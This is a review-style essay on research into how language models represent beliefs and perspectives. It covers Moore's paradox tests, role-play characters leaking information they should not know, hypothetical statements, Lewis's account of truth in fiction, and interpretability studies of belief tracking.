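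Reading aloud removes the absurdity too. Suppose a teacher asks Robin to read the sentence on a worksheet and add a comment. Robin reads "It is raining" and adds, "but I don't believe that it is." This makes sense because reading a sentence aloud doesn't commit Robin to believing it. KaBLE tests whether a model can report a belief stated in the text, while Moore's paradox can test whether it recognizes the belief implied by an assertion.

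### Testing the paradox on twelve models

*Assertion and Belief* (Zheng, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reports the first such test on language models. The test covered four Qwen3.5 models, four K2-Horizon models, three Gemma 4 models and Claude Haiku 5.5, each with and without reasoning. These models are recent but not the most capable, and the eleven open-weight models have at most 36 billion parameters.

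The researchers turned each of 200 simple statements, such as "The side gate is closed", into a coherent sentence ("The side gate is closed, but that's okay"), a Moorean sentence ("The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that") and a contradictory sentence ("The side gate is closed, but it isn't"). They then asked whether what Robin said made sense.

Overall, the models accepted the coherent sentences most often, the Moorean sentences less often and the contradictions least often, which is the same order in which people rank them. With reasoning, every family of models accepted the Moorean sentences less often, but K2 and Gemma still accepted them about half the time. Those answers may be reasonable. Zheng and colleagues describe the prompt as stating that Robin spoke sincerely, but the version they print leaves out "sincerely", so Robin could have been joking or quoting someone.

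A model might reject these sentences only because it has memorized Moore's famous example. To check this, Zheng and colleagues reworded the second half in three ways, such as "but I don't believe that is the case". They also wrote two versions with other material between the halves, such as "the back gate is closed". No family of models accepted the altered sentences more often than the originals, although a few individual models did. This rules out memory of one exact string of words, but not memory of a more general pattern, because every version still states something and then denies believing it.

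Robin says the same words in both versions of the reading-aloud test. In one version, a teacher asks each student to make a comment. In the other, the teacher asks them to read a printed sentence aloud and then comment on it, and the printed sentence is the first half of what Robin says. Zheng and colleagues used two other sentences as controls to check whether the classroom story made models more willing to accept anything Robin said. The table shows how much acceptance changed, in percentage points, when Robin was reading aloud.

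| Sentence | With reasoning | Without reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that. | +53 | +40 |
| The side gate is closed, but that's okay. | +6 | +15 |
| It's my turn, but I don't believe that. | −4 | +10 |

The last sentence is also Moorean, but "It's my turn" is not printed on the worksheet, so Robin is asserting it. Acceptance of this sentence rose far less than acceptance of the sentence about the gate, so the models responded to which words Robin was reading, not just to the mention of reading.

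The controls are not perfect. Models already tended to accept the coherent sentence, so its acceptance had less room to rise. "It's my turn, but I don't believe that" is also stranger than the sentence about the gate, because the story states that it is Robin's turn, and Robin would almost certainly know it. Without reasoning, the controls rose by 10 and 15 points, so the story may account for part of the 40-point rise. With reasoning, the difference is too large for this to matter much.

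### A listener who reasons about a speaker

A model could reach these judgments by applying a rule about a certain kind of sentence, or by working out what situation would lead Robin to say it. To tell these apart, Zheng and colleagues used the Rational Speech Act model, a mathematical account of how listeners interpret what people say. It has three parts:

- A literal listener considers every situation in which the sentence is true.
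- A speaker chooses among the things they could say, and prefers those that would best help the literal listener identify the actual situation.
- A pragmatic listener hears the sentence and asks which situations would have led such a speaker to choose it.

Let u be a sentence and s a situation. T(u, s) is 1 if u is true in s and 0 if it is not, and P(s) is how likely the situation is before anyone speaks. A(u, s) is 1 if the speaker may say u in s and 0 otherwise. In the standard model, a speaker may say anything true, so A is the same as T. When all situations are equally likely to begin with, the three parts are:

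Literal listener: L₀(s | u) ∝ P(s) · T(u, s)

Speaker: S₁(u | s) ∝ A(u, s) / Σ T(u, s′)

Pragmatic listener: L₁(s | u) ∝ P(s) · S₁(u | s)

The sign ∝ means the results have to be scaled so the probabilities add up to 1. The sum counts the situations in which the sentence is true. A sentence that is true in fewer situations is more informative, so the speaker is more likely to choose it.

Four situations show that the standard model fails on Moore's paradox. The Moorean sentence is again "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that."

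| Robin's situation | Is the Moorean sentence true? | Does it make sense to say it? |
|---|---|---|
| The gate is closed, and Robin has checked and believes it. | No | No |
| The gate is closed, but Robin has no evidence and no opinion. | Yes | No |
| The gate is closed and looked closed to Robin, who can't shake a feeling that it is open and believes that instead. | Yes | Yes |
| The gate is open and Robin knows it, but is reading aloud a note that it is closed. | No | Yes |

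If Robin may say anything true, the model allows the sentence in the second situation, Moore's original case, and forbids it in the fourth. Zheng and colleagues correct this by changing A to reflect what Robin is doing. Someone reading aloud may say what is printed, even if it is false. Someone asserting something may say only what their evidence supports, which rules out the second situation but allows the third.

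In the fourth situation, Robin can then say either "The side gate is closed" or the Moorean sentence. The first is true in three of the four situations and the second in two, so their weights are 1/3 and 1/2. Dividing each weight by their sum gives probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6. A pragmatic listener who hears the Moorean sentence now considers only the third and fourth situations, which matches the table.

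The third situation is open to dispute. Some philosophers hold that people should assert only what they believe, whatever their evidence. On that view, Robin should not say that the gate is closed.

### Where the listener and speaker disagree

Zheng and colleagues measured the two sides separately. They used twelve situations based on the models' suggestions of why Robin might say such things. For the speaker side, they gave a model a situation and had it rate how likely Robin was to say each of four sentences. For the listener side, they gave it one sentence and had it rate how likely each situation was. The speaker side measures the model's predictions of what Robin would say, not how the model itself uses language.

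As speakers, most of the models followed the rule that people assert only what they believe. In the third situation, they expected Robin to say that the gate was not closed, and most expected Robin not to say the Moorean sentence. But as listeners, they treated this situation as a possible explanation for the Moorean sentence.

Zheng and colleagues counted how often this happened in situations where a model, as speaker, ruled the sentence out. Across the four model families, the rate ranged from 2 to 34 percent without reasoning and from 27 to 58 percent with it. Only the 36-billion-parameter K2 matched its own speaker in every situation in both modes. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models' judgments of Moorean sentences do not come from reasoning about the speaker.

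This conclusion depends heavily on what counts as ruling a sentence out. The formula for the pragmatic listener gives a situation zero probability only if the speaker would never say the sentence there. Zheng and colleagues instead set a cutoff for each model, between 4 and 15 percent, and treated anything clearly below it as "never". But small differences below the cutoff can matter a lot. If Robin would say the sentence 3 percent of the time in one situation and 0.1 percent in each of the other eleven, a listener who hears it should be fairly confident that Robin is in the first.

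The published ratings for the smallest Qwen model illustrate the problem. With reasoning, it had a mismatch rate of 67 percent, among the highest of the twelve. Yet its listener ratings for the Moorean sentence correlate at about 0.78 with its speaker ratings across the twelve situations. If all the situations are equally likely initially, the formula predicts a correlation of 1. The model's listener ratings therefore follow its speaker ratings imperfectly, but much more closely than the mismatch rate suggests. The larger models might not show the same agreement.

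The mismatches also occur mostly when Robin has a false belief. In Moore's original case, where Robin has no evidence and no opinion, no model predicted that Robin would say the gate was closed or say the Moorean sentence.

People might show the same mismatch. If asked what Robin would say in the third situation, a person would probably choose "The side gate is not closed". The same person might well pick that situation as the best explanation if told that Robin had said the Moorean sentence. Zheng and colleagues did not give people these two tasks, so we don't know how closely people's interpretations as listeners would match their own expectations as speakers.

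### Would a person who knows the rule look different?

Zheng and colleagues think the models apply a rule memorized from texts about the paradox. Their main evidence is 1,741 samples of the models' written reasoning. Without a context, the models stated a rule and then rejected the sentence in 70 percent of the samples. When the context made the sentence acceptable, the models usually accepted it by reinterpreting it, for example by treating the first half as a report of what was in Robin's notes. In the classroom and rewording tests, the Qwen models and Claude Haiku named Moore in over 89 percent of their reasoning.

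But Zheng and colleagues count a model as stating a rule if it either names Moore's paradox or states that a sincere assertion implies belief. The name could be a memorized label for a kind of sentence, but the principle is Moore's own explanation, and it is about speakers. A model that uses the principle to conclude that Robin has implied a belief and then denied it is reasoning about Robin, even if it learned the principle from a philosophy text.

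A philosophy student could reason in almost the same way. The student would recognize the example as Moore's, recall that assertion implies belief, and reject the sentence. If told that Robin was reading aloud, the student would see that the rule no longer applied. The models' responses changed greatly in the reading-aloud test, as we should expect from someone who knows the rule and when it applies. A rule that simply marked such sentences as absurd would not produce that change.

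Claude Haiku sometimes applied the rule too rigidly. In the case where Robin has good evidence but can't shake a contrary feeling, it mentioned the rule every time and rejected the sentence because of it about half the time. A student might do the same, and a philosopher who thinks people should assert only what they believe would defend that answer.

One difference is that people don't need to have heard of Moore to find the sentence odd. They learn what assertion involves by talking to others, and a philosopher's rule describes something they can already do. The test can't show whether the models have a similar ability independent of the rule. Their written reasoning can't show this either because, as Zheng and colleagues acknowledge, it may not reflect how the models reach their answers.

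A test with an invented speech act would distinguish a model that only remembers Moore's paradox from one that can work out what a speaker implies. Suppose that in a game, saying "blick" before a sentence commits players to having seen what it describes, but not to believing it. "Blick, the gate is closed, but I haven't looked" should then be absurd, while "Blick, the gate is closed, but I don't believe it" should be acceptable. A model that only remembered Moore's paradox would tend to call the second sentence absurd too.

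## Playing a character who knows less than the model

A model that judges whether Robin makes sense answers as itself, but in role-play it has to speak as someone else, often someone who knows less than it does. *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models* (Zhang, 2026) tests whether models can do this. In one scene, a language model plays a game character who knows no Spanish. The character overhears two mechanics say in Spanish that there is a mirror in the warehouse. When a companion asks what they said, the character replies that they were talking about a mirror in the warehouse.

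This can happen because game software often gives the model more information than the character has. The software keeps a record of the scene, including who can hear whom and which languages each character knows, and passes it to the model along with the Spanish sentence. People also find it hard to set aside what they know when they reason about someone who knows less, which psychologists call the curse of knowledge. A false-belief question is at least about what a character thinks, but the companion asks only about the mechanics, so nothing in the question indicates the character's ignorance.

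### Scenes in pairs

A character could also name the warehouse by guessing. To separate guesses from leaks, Zhang wrote every scene in two versions that differ only in the hidden object and place. Each reply gets a score:

D = I(target) − I(foil)

I(target) is 1 if the reply names the object or place from its own version, and 0 otherwise. I(foil) is 1 if the reply names the object or place from the other version, and 0 otherwise. Net use is the average of D over both versions, in percentage points.

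Suppose version A has a mirror in the warehouse and version B has a wallet in the basement. A character uses the Spanish sentence in 60 percent of replies and otherwise guesses "Check the basement."

| | Version A | Version B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies that name the target | 60% | 100% | 80% |
| Replies that name the foil | 40% | 0% | 20% |
| Net use | 20 points | 100 points | 60 points |

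Counting only the targets would give 80 percent, which is too high because a guess of "basement" happens to be right in version B. The same guess counts against the character in version A, so the guesses cancel out, leaving the true rate of 60 points. The score can't be used to tell which replies were guesses.

The main test had 96 basic scenes, each with the speech in Chinese, Japanese and Spanish, plus versions with English speech that the character could not hear. When meaningless noise replaced the speech, the characters named the target only 0.3 percent of the time.

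### Right about the character, wrong as the character

Eleven open-weight models with up to 40 billion parameters averaged 66.7 points of net use when the record listed the languages the character knew, and 72.2 points when the record marked English speech as inaudible. No model scored below 45 points in either condition.

In a separate query, Zhang gave the models the same record and asked, out of character, whether the character could understand the speech. Ten of the eleven models answered correctly in at least 87 percent of the scenes. Net use was 68.4 points in the scenes where a model answered correctly, so misreading the record does not explain the leak. Misreading explains more of the leak for unheard speech, because two models, Phi-4 and Nemotron-3-Nano, often answered that the character could hear it.

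In one scene from a second experiment, Alex says that the glove is in the church, and the record marks this as inaudible to Mira. Qwen3.5-9B answered no when asked whether Mira heard it, but when speaking as Mira, it said, "I heard Alex mention the glove is in the church." In the other version, Mira reported a broom in the stairwell.

Net use was 81.7 points when the companion asked what the people had said, which invites an informative answer, but it was still about 50 points when the companion asked only whether the character had caught it or what to do next. Adding a sentence saying that the character did not speak the language lowered net use by 32.7 points, though it stayed between 39 and 69 points for six models.

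The second experiment used invented characters and covered other kinds of hidden information. Net use was 74.7 points for unheard speech, 72.0 for private messages, 60.6 for unseen actions and 35.6 for speech in an unknown language. The leak also affected decisions. When characters had to choose between two places to search, four models chose place A 49 to 63 points more often if the hidden object was there than if it was in place B.

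### Models that keep the secret

Six proprietary models did much better, with one exception. The next table gives net use for these models and for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a large open-weight model. The companion always asked what the people had said, the question that caused the most leaks. The eleven smaller models scored 82 and 87 points on that question in the first two conditions.

| Model | Known languages listed | Speech marked inaudible | Speech marked not understood |
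|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.9 |
| Grok 4.7 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.2 | −0.2 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.6 | 9.0 | 0.0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 5.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 26.0 | 8.0 | 35.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 71.2 | 78.3 | 43.4 |

When the character could understand the speech, all six proprietary models passed it on about 99 percent of the time, so they were not simply keeping quiet. Claude Sonnet 5.5 was the exception because it also leaked speech the character could not understand. Oddly, it leaked more when the record explicitly stated that the character had not understood. These scores come from the lowest reasoning setting each model allowed. With high reasoning effort, Sonnet's net use in the first condition fell from 26 to 3 points, and it still reported everything the character could understand.

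Reasoning helped the open-weight models less. Across seven of them, the average leak of foreign speech didn't change, and the average leak of unheard speech fell by 8.5 points, almost entirely because Qwen3.8-27B fell from 73 to 18. GLM-4.7-Flash's leak of foreign speech rose from 63 to 89 points. In one case, it noted in its reasoning that two people were gossiping in a language the character didn't understand, then revealed where the wallet was in its reply.

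### The same boundary in a different layout

Gemma-4-31B leaked unheard speech in about half of its replies in the first experiment and almost never in the second, although the character's situation was the same. To find out why, Zhang started from the second experiment's prompts and replaced one part at a time with its counterpart from the first. These are the net-use scores for four of the models:

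| Part replaced | Gemma-4-31B | Qwen3.8-27B | Falcon-H1-34B | Phi-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 9 | 31 | 98 |
| General instructions | 0 | 10 | 26 | 95 |
| Character description | 1 | 68 | 70 | 94 |
| Layout of the scene record | 62 | 19 | 87 | 86 |
| Companion's question | 14 | 9 | 100 | 100 |
| All four | 100 | 78 | 100 | 100 |

Changing only the layout raised Gemma's score from 0 to 62 points, and from 0 to 96 on a fresh set of scenes. For Qwen3.8-27B, the character description had the largest effect. None of these changes affected what the character could hear, so they should not have changed the answers of a model that applied a general rule about hearing.

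Two proprietary models were also sensitive to the format. Replacing all four parts raised Gemini 3.1 Pro from 0 to 21 points and Claude Sonnet 5.5 from 0.5 to 13. The other four stayed at or below 1 point, so their success shows no sign of depending on these details.

### Writing as the author or the narrator

Zhang suggests that models leak hidden content because they continue a scene as an author who knows everything would. Novelists often translate foreign speech for the reader and mention things that their characters failed to notice. In a third experiment, the models wrote the character's line as the scene's author instead of playing the character. Net use was 76 points for foreign speech and 81 for unheard speech, only 6 points lower than in role-play. When the models described the scene as a narrator, who is allowed to know everything, they used the hidden content almost every time.

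These results fit the explanation but don't rule out others. An author writing dialogue also has to limit a character to what that character knows, so anything that kept a model from applying this limit would affect both tasks. The comparison does make it unlikely that speaking in the first person is the main cause. The study did not examine the models' training texts, so it can't show whether novels taught them this habit.

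### Showing the model only what the character perceives

The most reliable remedy was to have software edit the model's input, replacing each event the character could not follow with the part they could observe, such as "Alex appears to put something away." For the eleven open-weight models, this lowered average net use in the second experiment from 60.7 points to zero, and the characters still reported what they were allowed to know. Deleting the event altogether also stopped the leak, but the characters mentioned the visible part only 32 percent of the time, compared with 100 percent when software replaced the event.

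This solves the problem for a game developer whose records are accurate. It works because the model never receives the sentences it might leak, so it doesn't improve the model's grasp of the boundary.

When no such record exists, the model can first list what the character perceives and then answer from the list. This cut net use by 64.7 percent in the first experiment. It worked well for models that wrote accurate lists, such as Gemma-4-31B. But GLM-4.7-Flash included the hidden content in 91 percent of its lists for foreign speech, and Qwen3.5-9B did so in 53 percent.

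### A missing boundary or an idle one

These failures could have two explanations. The model may not track the limits of the character's knowledge while speaking as the character, and may identify them only when someone asks. Or it may track those limits throughout but not use them to decide what the character says.

Some evidence suggests that models playing a character don't limit their answers to what the character could know. In *Concept Incongruence*, Bai, Peng and colleagues (2025) had models play 100 historical figures and asked about American presidents who took office after the figure had died. Llama 3.1 8B declined to answer or said it didn't know only 18.7 percent of the time, and it often gave the answer anyway. One model playing Marie Curie said she did not know who the 46th president was, then had her ask her husband, who told her it was Joe Biden.

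A probe of Llama's internal activity identified whether a person was dead with nearly 100 percent accuracy when the prompt asked for facts about them, but with only about 85 percent accuracy when the model played them. Role-play therefore seems to blur the information, but 85 percent is far too high for this to explain why the model usually failed to hold back. The prompt also did not specify whether the dead person should know about later events, and Bai and colleagues accept that some users would want Marilyn Monroe to discuss current politics. When they added the year of death and told the model not to go beyond it, the rate at which Llama declined rose by 75.5 percentage points, so much of the original failure may come from an unclear request.

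Models playing a character can usually say whether the character knows something, but they often fail to apply that limit when answering other questions. *CHARM* (Han, Park and colleagues, 2026) asked models playing Shakespeare whether they knew Beth Harmon, the chess prodigy of a television drama, and separately who had taught her chess. The right answers are "No" and "I cannot answer that question." Across the study's 40 characters, GPT-4o was right 91.3 percent of the time on the first kind of question and 18.9 percent on the second. The newer GPT-5.5 scored 86.9 and 45.2 percent. GPT-5.5 rarely made mistakes about modern things such as smartphones, but on questions about people like Harmon it nearly always chose an answer instead of declining.

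Han and colleagues conclude that the models mostly recognize the boundary but fail to suppress what they know. This fits GPT-5.5, which gave the true answer in 519 of the 643 cases where it had denied knowing the person and then answered anyway. It fits GPT-4o poorly, since that model gave the true answer in only 60 of the roughly 570 such cases their figures imply. GPT-4o usually picked a false option, so it failed to decline but didn't reveal the true answer.

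Asking both questions in the same conversation raised GPT-4o's rate of declining questions about people from 10.4 to 80.6 percent. Gu and colleagues found a similar effect with the stories about Mary and the moldy chips. When they reminded Claude 3.5 Sonnet of its own answer about what the character knew, its accuracy in judging the character's behavior rose from 24.9 to 84.1 percent. Either reading can explain these gains, since the earlier answer may supply a missing boundary or give more weight to an existing one. Han and colleagues point out that GPT-4o may also have declined only because that was consistent with its earlier "No".

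The lists that models wrote for Zhang are more informative. Qwen3.5-9B could usually answer yes or no about whether a character understood a language, yet half of its lists of what the character understood contained the hidden content. It evidently didn't know the boundary well enough to separate what the character understood from what was hidden, even when that was the whole task. In other replies, the model seems to know the boundary but not apply it, since it states the limit and immediately breaks it: "I can't understand a word they're saying. Something about the parking lot, though." The correct yes-or-no answers rule out only the simplest version of the first reading, in which the model can't work out what the character understands. They came from separate queries, so they can't show whether the boundary was present while the model was speaking.

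### Hypothetical statements

The hidden fact in a role-play scene is in the prompt, but knowledge from training can also cross a boundary. An early test used hypothetical statements, which describe things that may not be so. Basmov, Goldberg and Tsarfaty (2024), in *LLMs' Reading Comprehension Is Affected by Parametric Knowledge*, started with 50 simple facts and made three versions of each:

| Version | Example |
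|---|---|
| Agrees with what the model knows | Mary Wollstonecraft fought for women's rights. |
| Contradicts it | Mary Wollstonecraft fought for immigrants' rights. |
| Invented | The Zogloxians fought for women's rights. |

They then made the statements negative or hypothetical. One new statement was that the Zogloxians would have fought for women's rights if their society had been progressive. The question was still what the Zogloxians fought for. The text no longer answered it, so the models were supposed to return "None".

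The models, all from 2023, handled plain statements about invented people almost perfectly, and most did well with "did not". They did much worse with "might have" and "if". ChatGPT answered "women's rights" to the question about the Zogloxians. In nearly 95 percent of its errors on the invented statements, it ignored the word or phrase that changed the meaning.

Knowledge from training made this harder. LLaMA 2, Mixtral and GPT-4 (with one of its two prompts) could set aside what they knew when a plain statement contradicted it, but their knowledge affected their answers again when the statements were hypothetical. The models were more likely to treat a hypothetical statement as fact if it matched what they knew. When it contradicted their knowledge, most of them answered "None" more often. This raised their scores, but they were reacting to the contradiction rather than to the hypothetical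 wording. Sometimes they ignored the text altogether. One model was told that the Deutsche Mark may be the currency of Germany now, and answered that the currency was the euro.

Some of these errors are less serious than they appear from the scores. A person who read that the Zogloxians might have fought for women's rights could sensibly answer "possibly women's rights", but the models had to choose between copying words from the text and returning "None". The question also presupposes that the Zogloxians fought for something. Telling the models to use only the text improved the scores, though hypothetical statements remained harder than plain ones. Basmov and colleagues gave the models no solved examples because the sentence patterns were so regular that a model could have copied the right response without understanding the sentences.

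### What is true in a story

A boundary that kept out all outside knowledge would also be wrong. The character who knows no Spanish still knows what a warehouse is, and readers assume that Sherlock Holmes has a liver although no story needs to mention it. In *Truth in fiction*, the philosopher David Lewis (1978) proposed a rule for what carries over. Under this rule, a story's truths are whatever is true in the possible worlds that differ least from ours among those where someone tells the story as known fact. Holmes has a liver because a world in which he lacked one would differ from ours more than the story requires.

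Lewis also offered a second version, which compares these worlds with the beliefs of the community where the story originated. If everyone there believed in ghosts, an old house in the story might be haunted even if the author never says so.

*Finding Flawed Fictions* (2025) builds on this rule to define one kind of plot hole as a statement whose opposite follows from the rest of the story and the real-world facts that carry over into it. If a violinist loses a hand in chapter one and plays with both hands in chapter five, the story contradicts the real-world fact that hands don't grow back.

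Pichler and Pagel (2026), in *Evaluating Humanities Theory Alignment in Large Language Models*, tested whether models' judgments follow Lewis. They wrote sentences about two short German stories and labeled each one three times, going by what the story states, by present-day knowledge and by what people believed when the author wrote it. These examples are about Arthur Schnitzler's *Amerika*, in which a man arriving in America remembers his former lover Anna:

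| Sentence | Stated in the story | Present-day knowledge | Beliefs at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna was once the narrator's lover. | True | True | True |
| The narrator hated the smell of Anna's hair. | False | False | False |
| Anna's scent can be precisely analyzed. | False | True | False |
| The Emperor of Austria-Hungary is named Franz Joseph. | False | False | True |

Some labels are debatable. Franz Joseph was emperor when Schnitzler wrote, so he would presumably also be emperor in the world most like ours in which the story happened. Philosophers also dispute the rule itself. Pichler and Pagel mention Gregory Currie's objection that it makes countless irrelevant facts true in every story. In *Truth in Fiction Reprised*, García-Carpintero defends a developed version of Lewis's account against its critics.

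The best results all came from a version of Google's Gemini Flash. On a scale where 1 is perfect, it scored 0.99 to 1.00 against the labels for what the story states, and 0.84 to 0.92 against the other two sets. Explaining Lewis's principle in the prompt usually lowered the models' scores, and the average fell from about 0.83 to 0.67. Part of this drop came from Claude Sonnet 4.5, which failed completely on some of these prompts. Guessing would do better on a true-or-false task, so Claude may not have been returning a usable label.

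The high scores are weak evidence that the models follow Lewis. Under the plain prompt, models judged only whether a sentence was true or false with respect to the text, so they could not know which set of labels applied. For the second story, Wolfgang Borchert's *Das Brot*, this prompt still gave the best results on all three sets, which is possible only if the sets agree on most sentences. Gemini's answers were closest to the labels for what the story states, which suggests that it mainly went by the text, in line with the prompt's instruction. A better test would use only sentences on which the three sets disagree, like the one about the emperor, and check whether a model changes its answer when the principle changes.

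## How models keep belief, fiction and reality apart internally

When a model answers "blue" about Anna's belief and "red" about the cup itself, something in its internal activity must cause the different answers. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes a 2024 study by Zhu and colleagues, who gave false-belief stories to two small models, Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-7B. Using probes, they could separately read what the main character believed and what was true from the models' internal activity. But a probe can find information that a model doesn't use, so later studies change the internal activity and check whether the answer changes too.

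### Swapping part of a model's internal state

An interchange intervention copies internal state from one run of a model into another. Suppose the source text is "Ben believes the bowl is red" and the base text is "Anna believes the cup is blue", each followed by a question about the color. Researchers run the model on the source text and save its internal state, the list of numbers for one token after one layer. They then run the model on the base text, replace all or part of the state at the same token position and layer with the corresponding saved numbers, and check whether the answer changes from "blue" to "red".

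Copying the whole state doesn't show where the color is, because the state also contains other information, such as the object. Copying a few of the numbers may not isolate the color either, because networks usually spread information across many numbers. In a state with only two numbers, for example, the dot product with (0.6, 0.8) could give the color (1 for blue, −1 for red), and the dot product with (0.8, −0.6) could give the object (1 for the cup, −1 for the bowl).

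| | State | Color | Object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base: Anna's blue cup | (1.4, 0.2) | 1 | 1 |
| Source: Ben's red bowl | (−1.4, −0.2) | −1 | −1 |
| Base with the first number copied | (−1.4, 0.2) | −0.68 | −1.24 |
| Base with the color direction copied | (0.2, −1.4) | −1 | 1 |

Copying the first number changes both the color and the object. To change only the color, researchers move the base state along the color direction u = (0.6, 0.8) until its color matches the source's:

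h_new = h_base + u (u · (h_source − h_base))

The source state minus the base state is (−2.8, −0.4), and its dot product with u is −2. The new state is therefore (1.4, 0.2) − 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.2, −1.4), which represents a red cup.

In a real model, each state has thousands of numbers and nobody knows the color direction in advance. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, introduced a way to find it called Distributed Alignment Search (DAS):

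1. Researchers prepare many pairs of texts and work out what the model should answer after each swap if their hypothesis is right. For the cup, this is the source text's color.
2. They start with an arbitrary subspace of one or more directions and make the swaps.
3. They adjust the directions so that the predicted answers become more probable, leaving the model's own parameters unchanged, and repeat.
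4. They test the resulting subspace on new pairs.

Geiger and colleagues tried DAS on a small network that had learned to judge, given two pairs of objects, whether both pairs matched or neither did. DAS found separate subspaces for whether the first pair matched and whether the second did, and up to 100 percent of the swaps had the predicted effect. The best result from searching through groups of individual neurons was 60 percent.

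### How a model looks up what Bob believes

Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, used interchange interventions to trace how models answer questions about characters in simple stories. In one story, Bob fills a bottle with beer, and then Carla fills a cup with coffee. The question is what Bob believes the bottle contains. In Llama-3-70B-Instruct, a model with 70 billion parameters, Prakash and colleagues found these steps:

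1. The model gives each character, object and drink an ordering ID, a code for whether it came first or second among things of its kind. Bob, the bottle and the beer each get "first", and Carla, the cup and the coffee each get "second".
2. It copies the IDs of Bob and the bottle to the token "beer", next to the beer's own ID. It does the same for Carla, the cup and "coffee".
3. When the question mentions Bob and the bottle, the model copies their IDs to the final token. Attention matches them with the same IDs at "beer" and retrieves the beer's ID, "first drink". This is the binding lookback.
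4. Attention uses "first drink" to find the token "beer" again and retrieves the word itself. This is the answer lookback.

In any lookback, the model puts one copy of an ID beside information it may need later and another at the point where it needs that information. This suits a model that reads the story before the question. If the question is what Bob believes the cup contains, no drink has the matching pair of IDs, and the correct answer is "unknown".

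The best evidence for this account is a swap that makes the model give an answer wrong for both texts. The base text is the story above with a question about Carla's cup, so the answer is "coffee". In the source text, Carla fills her cup first, with tea, so the answer is "tea". Prakash and colleagues copied the state of the final token from the source to the base. When they copied it after layer 56, the model answered "tea", which means the word had already reached the final token. When they copied it between layers 34 and 52, the model answered "beer", because at that stage the final token held "first drink" rather than the word "tea", and the first drink in the base text is beer.

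Another test supports the idea that there are two copies. When the researchers swapped the IDs of the characters and objects in the story, the answer did not reliably change, because both copies changed and still matched. When they also held the states of the drink tokens fixed, the copies no longer matched as before, and the model named the other drink.

Some stories add a sentence such as "Bob can observe Carla's actions." In a process called the visibility lookback, the model creates an ID for this sentence and later uses it to retrieve information about Carla, so it can answer that Bob believes the cup contains coffee. Between layers 24 and 31, swapping the model's internal state had an effect only when it was done at both the sentence and the question, as we'd expect if the two copies of the ID have to match. Prakash and colleagues suspect that the retrieved information is Carla's ordering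 ID, but they can't confirm this with only two characters.

Llama-3.1-405B and Qwen2.5-14B gave similar results. However, the characters in these stories either know what a container holds or have no belief about it, so the main experiments concern ignorance rather than false belief. Prakash and colleagues repeated some of the experiments on BigToM, an existing set of stories that includes false beliefs, and found the same steps at similar layers. But the model stored the information in different subspaces, so a subspace found with one set of stories may not work for another.

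Ordering IDs also become less useful as a text introduces more people and things. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) gave nine models lists such as "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie" and asked questions such as who loves pie. In lists of 20 groups, position determined the answer at the beginning and end but accounted for only about 20 percent of the model's behavior in the middle. The models also found answers by matching the word "pie" and by following a direct pointer to "Ann". A combination of the three methods predicted the models' output probabilities with 95 percent agreement. These lists contain no beliefs, but a story with many characters would probably also require more than ordering IDs.

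### A slot for the color and a router for the question

Steele and colleagues studied false beliefs with texts such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." A model could store each color with a tag showing whether it is believed or real. If it does, a subspace that controls answers about Anna's belief should have little effect on answers about the cup's real color.

They used DAS to train a subspace at the color's token on questions about the belief and applied it to questions about reality, then did the reverse. In this table, 100 percent would mean a subspace controls the other kind of answer as well as the kind it was trained on.

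| Model | Transfer between belief and reality (%) |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 95 |
| Mistral-7B | 89 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 87 |

Steele and colleagues summarize the transfer as 89 to 95 percent, although OLMo-2's average is slightly lower (89 percent in one direction and 85 in the other). Random subspaces had almost no effect. They conclude that the subspace is a general "value slot" that holds a color whether it is believed or real.

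The models select between belief and reality at the end of the question, in subspaces the researchers call routers. To find these, the researchers used a text in which a cup is red but Anna believes it is blue. The models usually complete "The cup is" with the real color, "red". The researchers then copied part of the internal state from a text about a different object and color, such as "Anna believes the bowl is green", into the final token of the unfinished sentence. If the copied part held a color, the answer should become "green". If it determined whether to use the believed or the real color, the answer should become "blue". It became "blue" every time. A similar swap from a text about reality changed answers about Anna's belief from "blue" to "red".

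The models use separate routers for belief and reality. In the three main models, using one router in place of the other had at most 16 percent of the normal effect. Removing a router from an otherwise normal run had a large effect. In OLMo-2, removing the belief router cut accuracy on belief questions from 96 percent to 0, and removing the reality router cut accuracy on reality questions from 100 percent to 2. Removing a random subspace of the same size changed almost nothing. These removals are better evidence than the swaps because they show that the model depends on the routers even when nothing is inserted.

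However, one of their checks failed. Copying in the belief router should not affect a question that is already about a belief, but in Qwen it disrupted some of the answers. Steele and colleagues think this put the model into slightly unnatural internal states, a general risk that *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) examines. In Mistral, the effect was too close to that of copying in a random subspace to be informative.

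*Mechanist* (2026) provides separate evidence that models use particular components for beliefs. Its AI system, which investigates how other models work, found "belief heads" in the Pythia models. These are attention heads, units that carry out attention side by side in a layer. Some handle personal beliefs and others handle beliefs attributed to someone else. Disabling the belief heads confirmed their roles, and the system found similar ones in OLMo.

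### Beliefs a reader has to infer

A text can also leave a belief unstated. In a test by Steele and colleagues, Anna paints a cup blue, Ben paints it red, and Carol, who sees only Anna, should think it is blue. When the researchers changed which painter Carol saw, Qwen2.5-7B changed its answer in 99 percent of cases. When the text stated a belief outright, adding a sentence about what the person saw never changed Qwen's answer.

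GPT-4o mini also handled most texts that combined the two. These texts stated a character's belief about an object's color and then described someone painting the object another color. The model gave the new color 91 percent of the time when the character saw this happen, and the original color 84 percent of the time when the character didn't.

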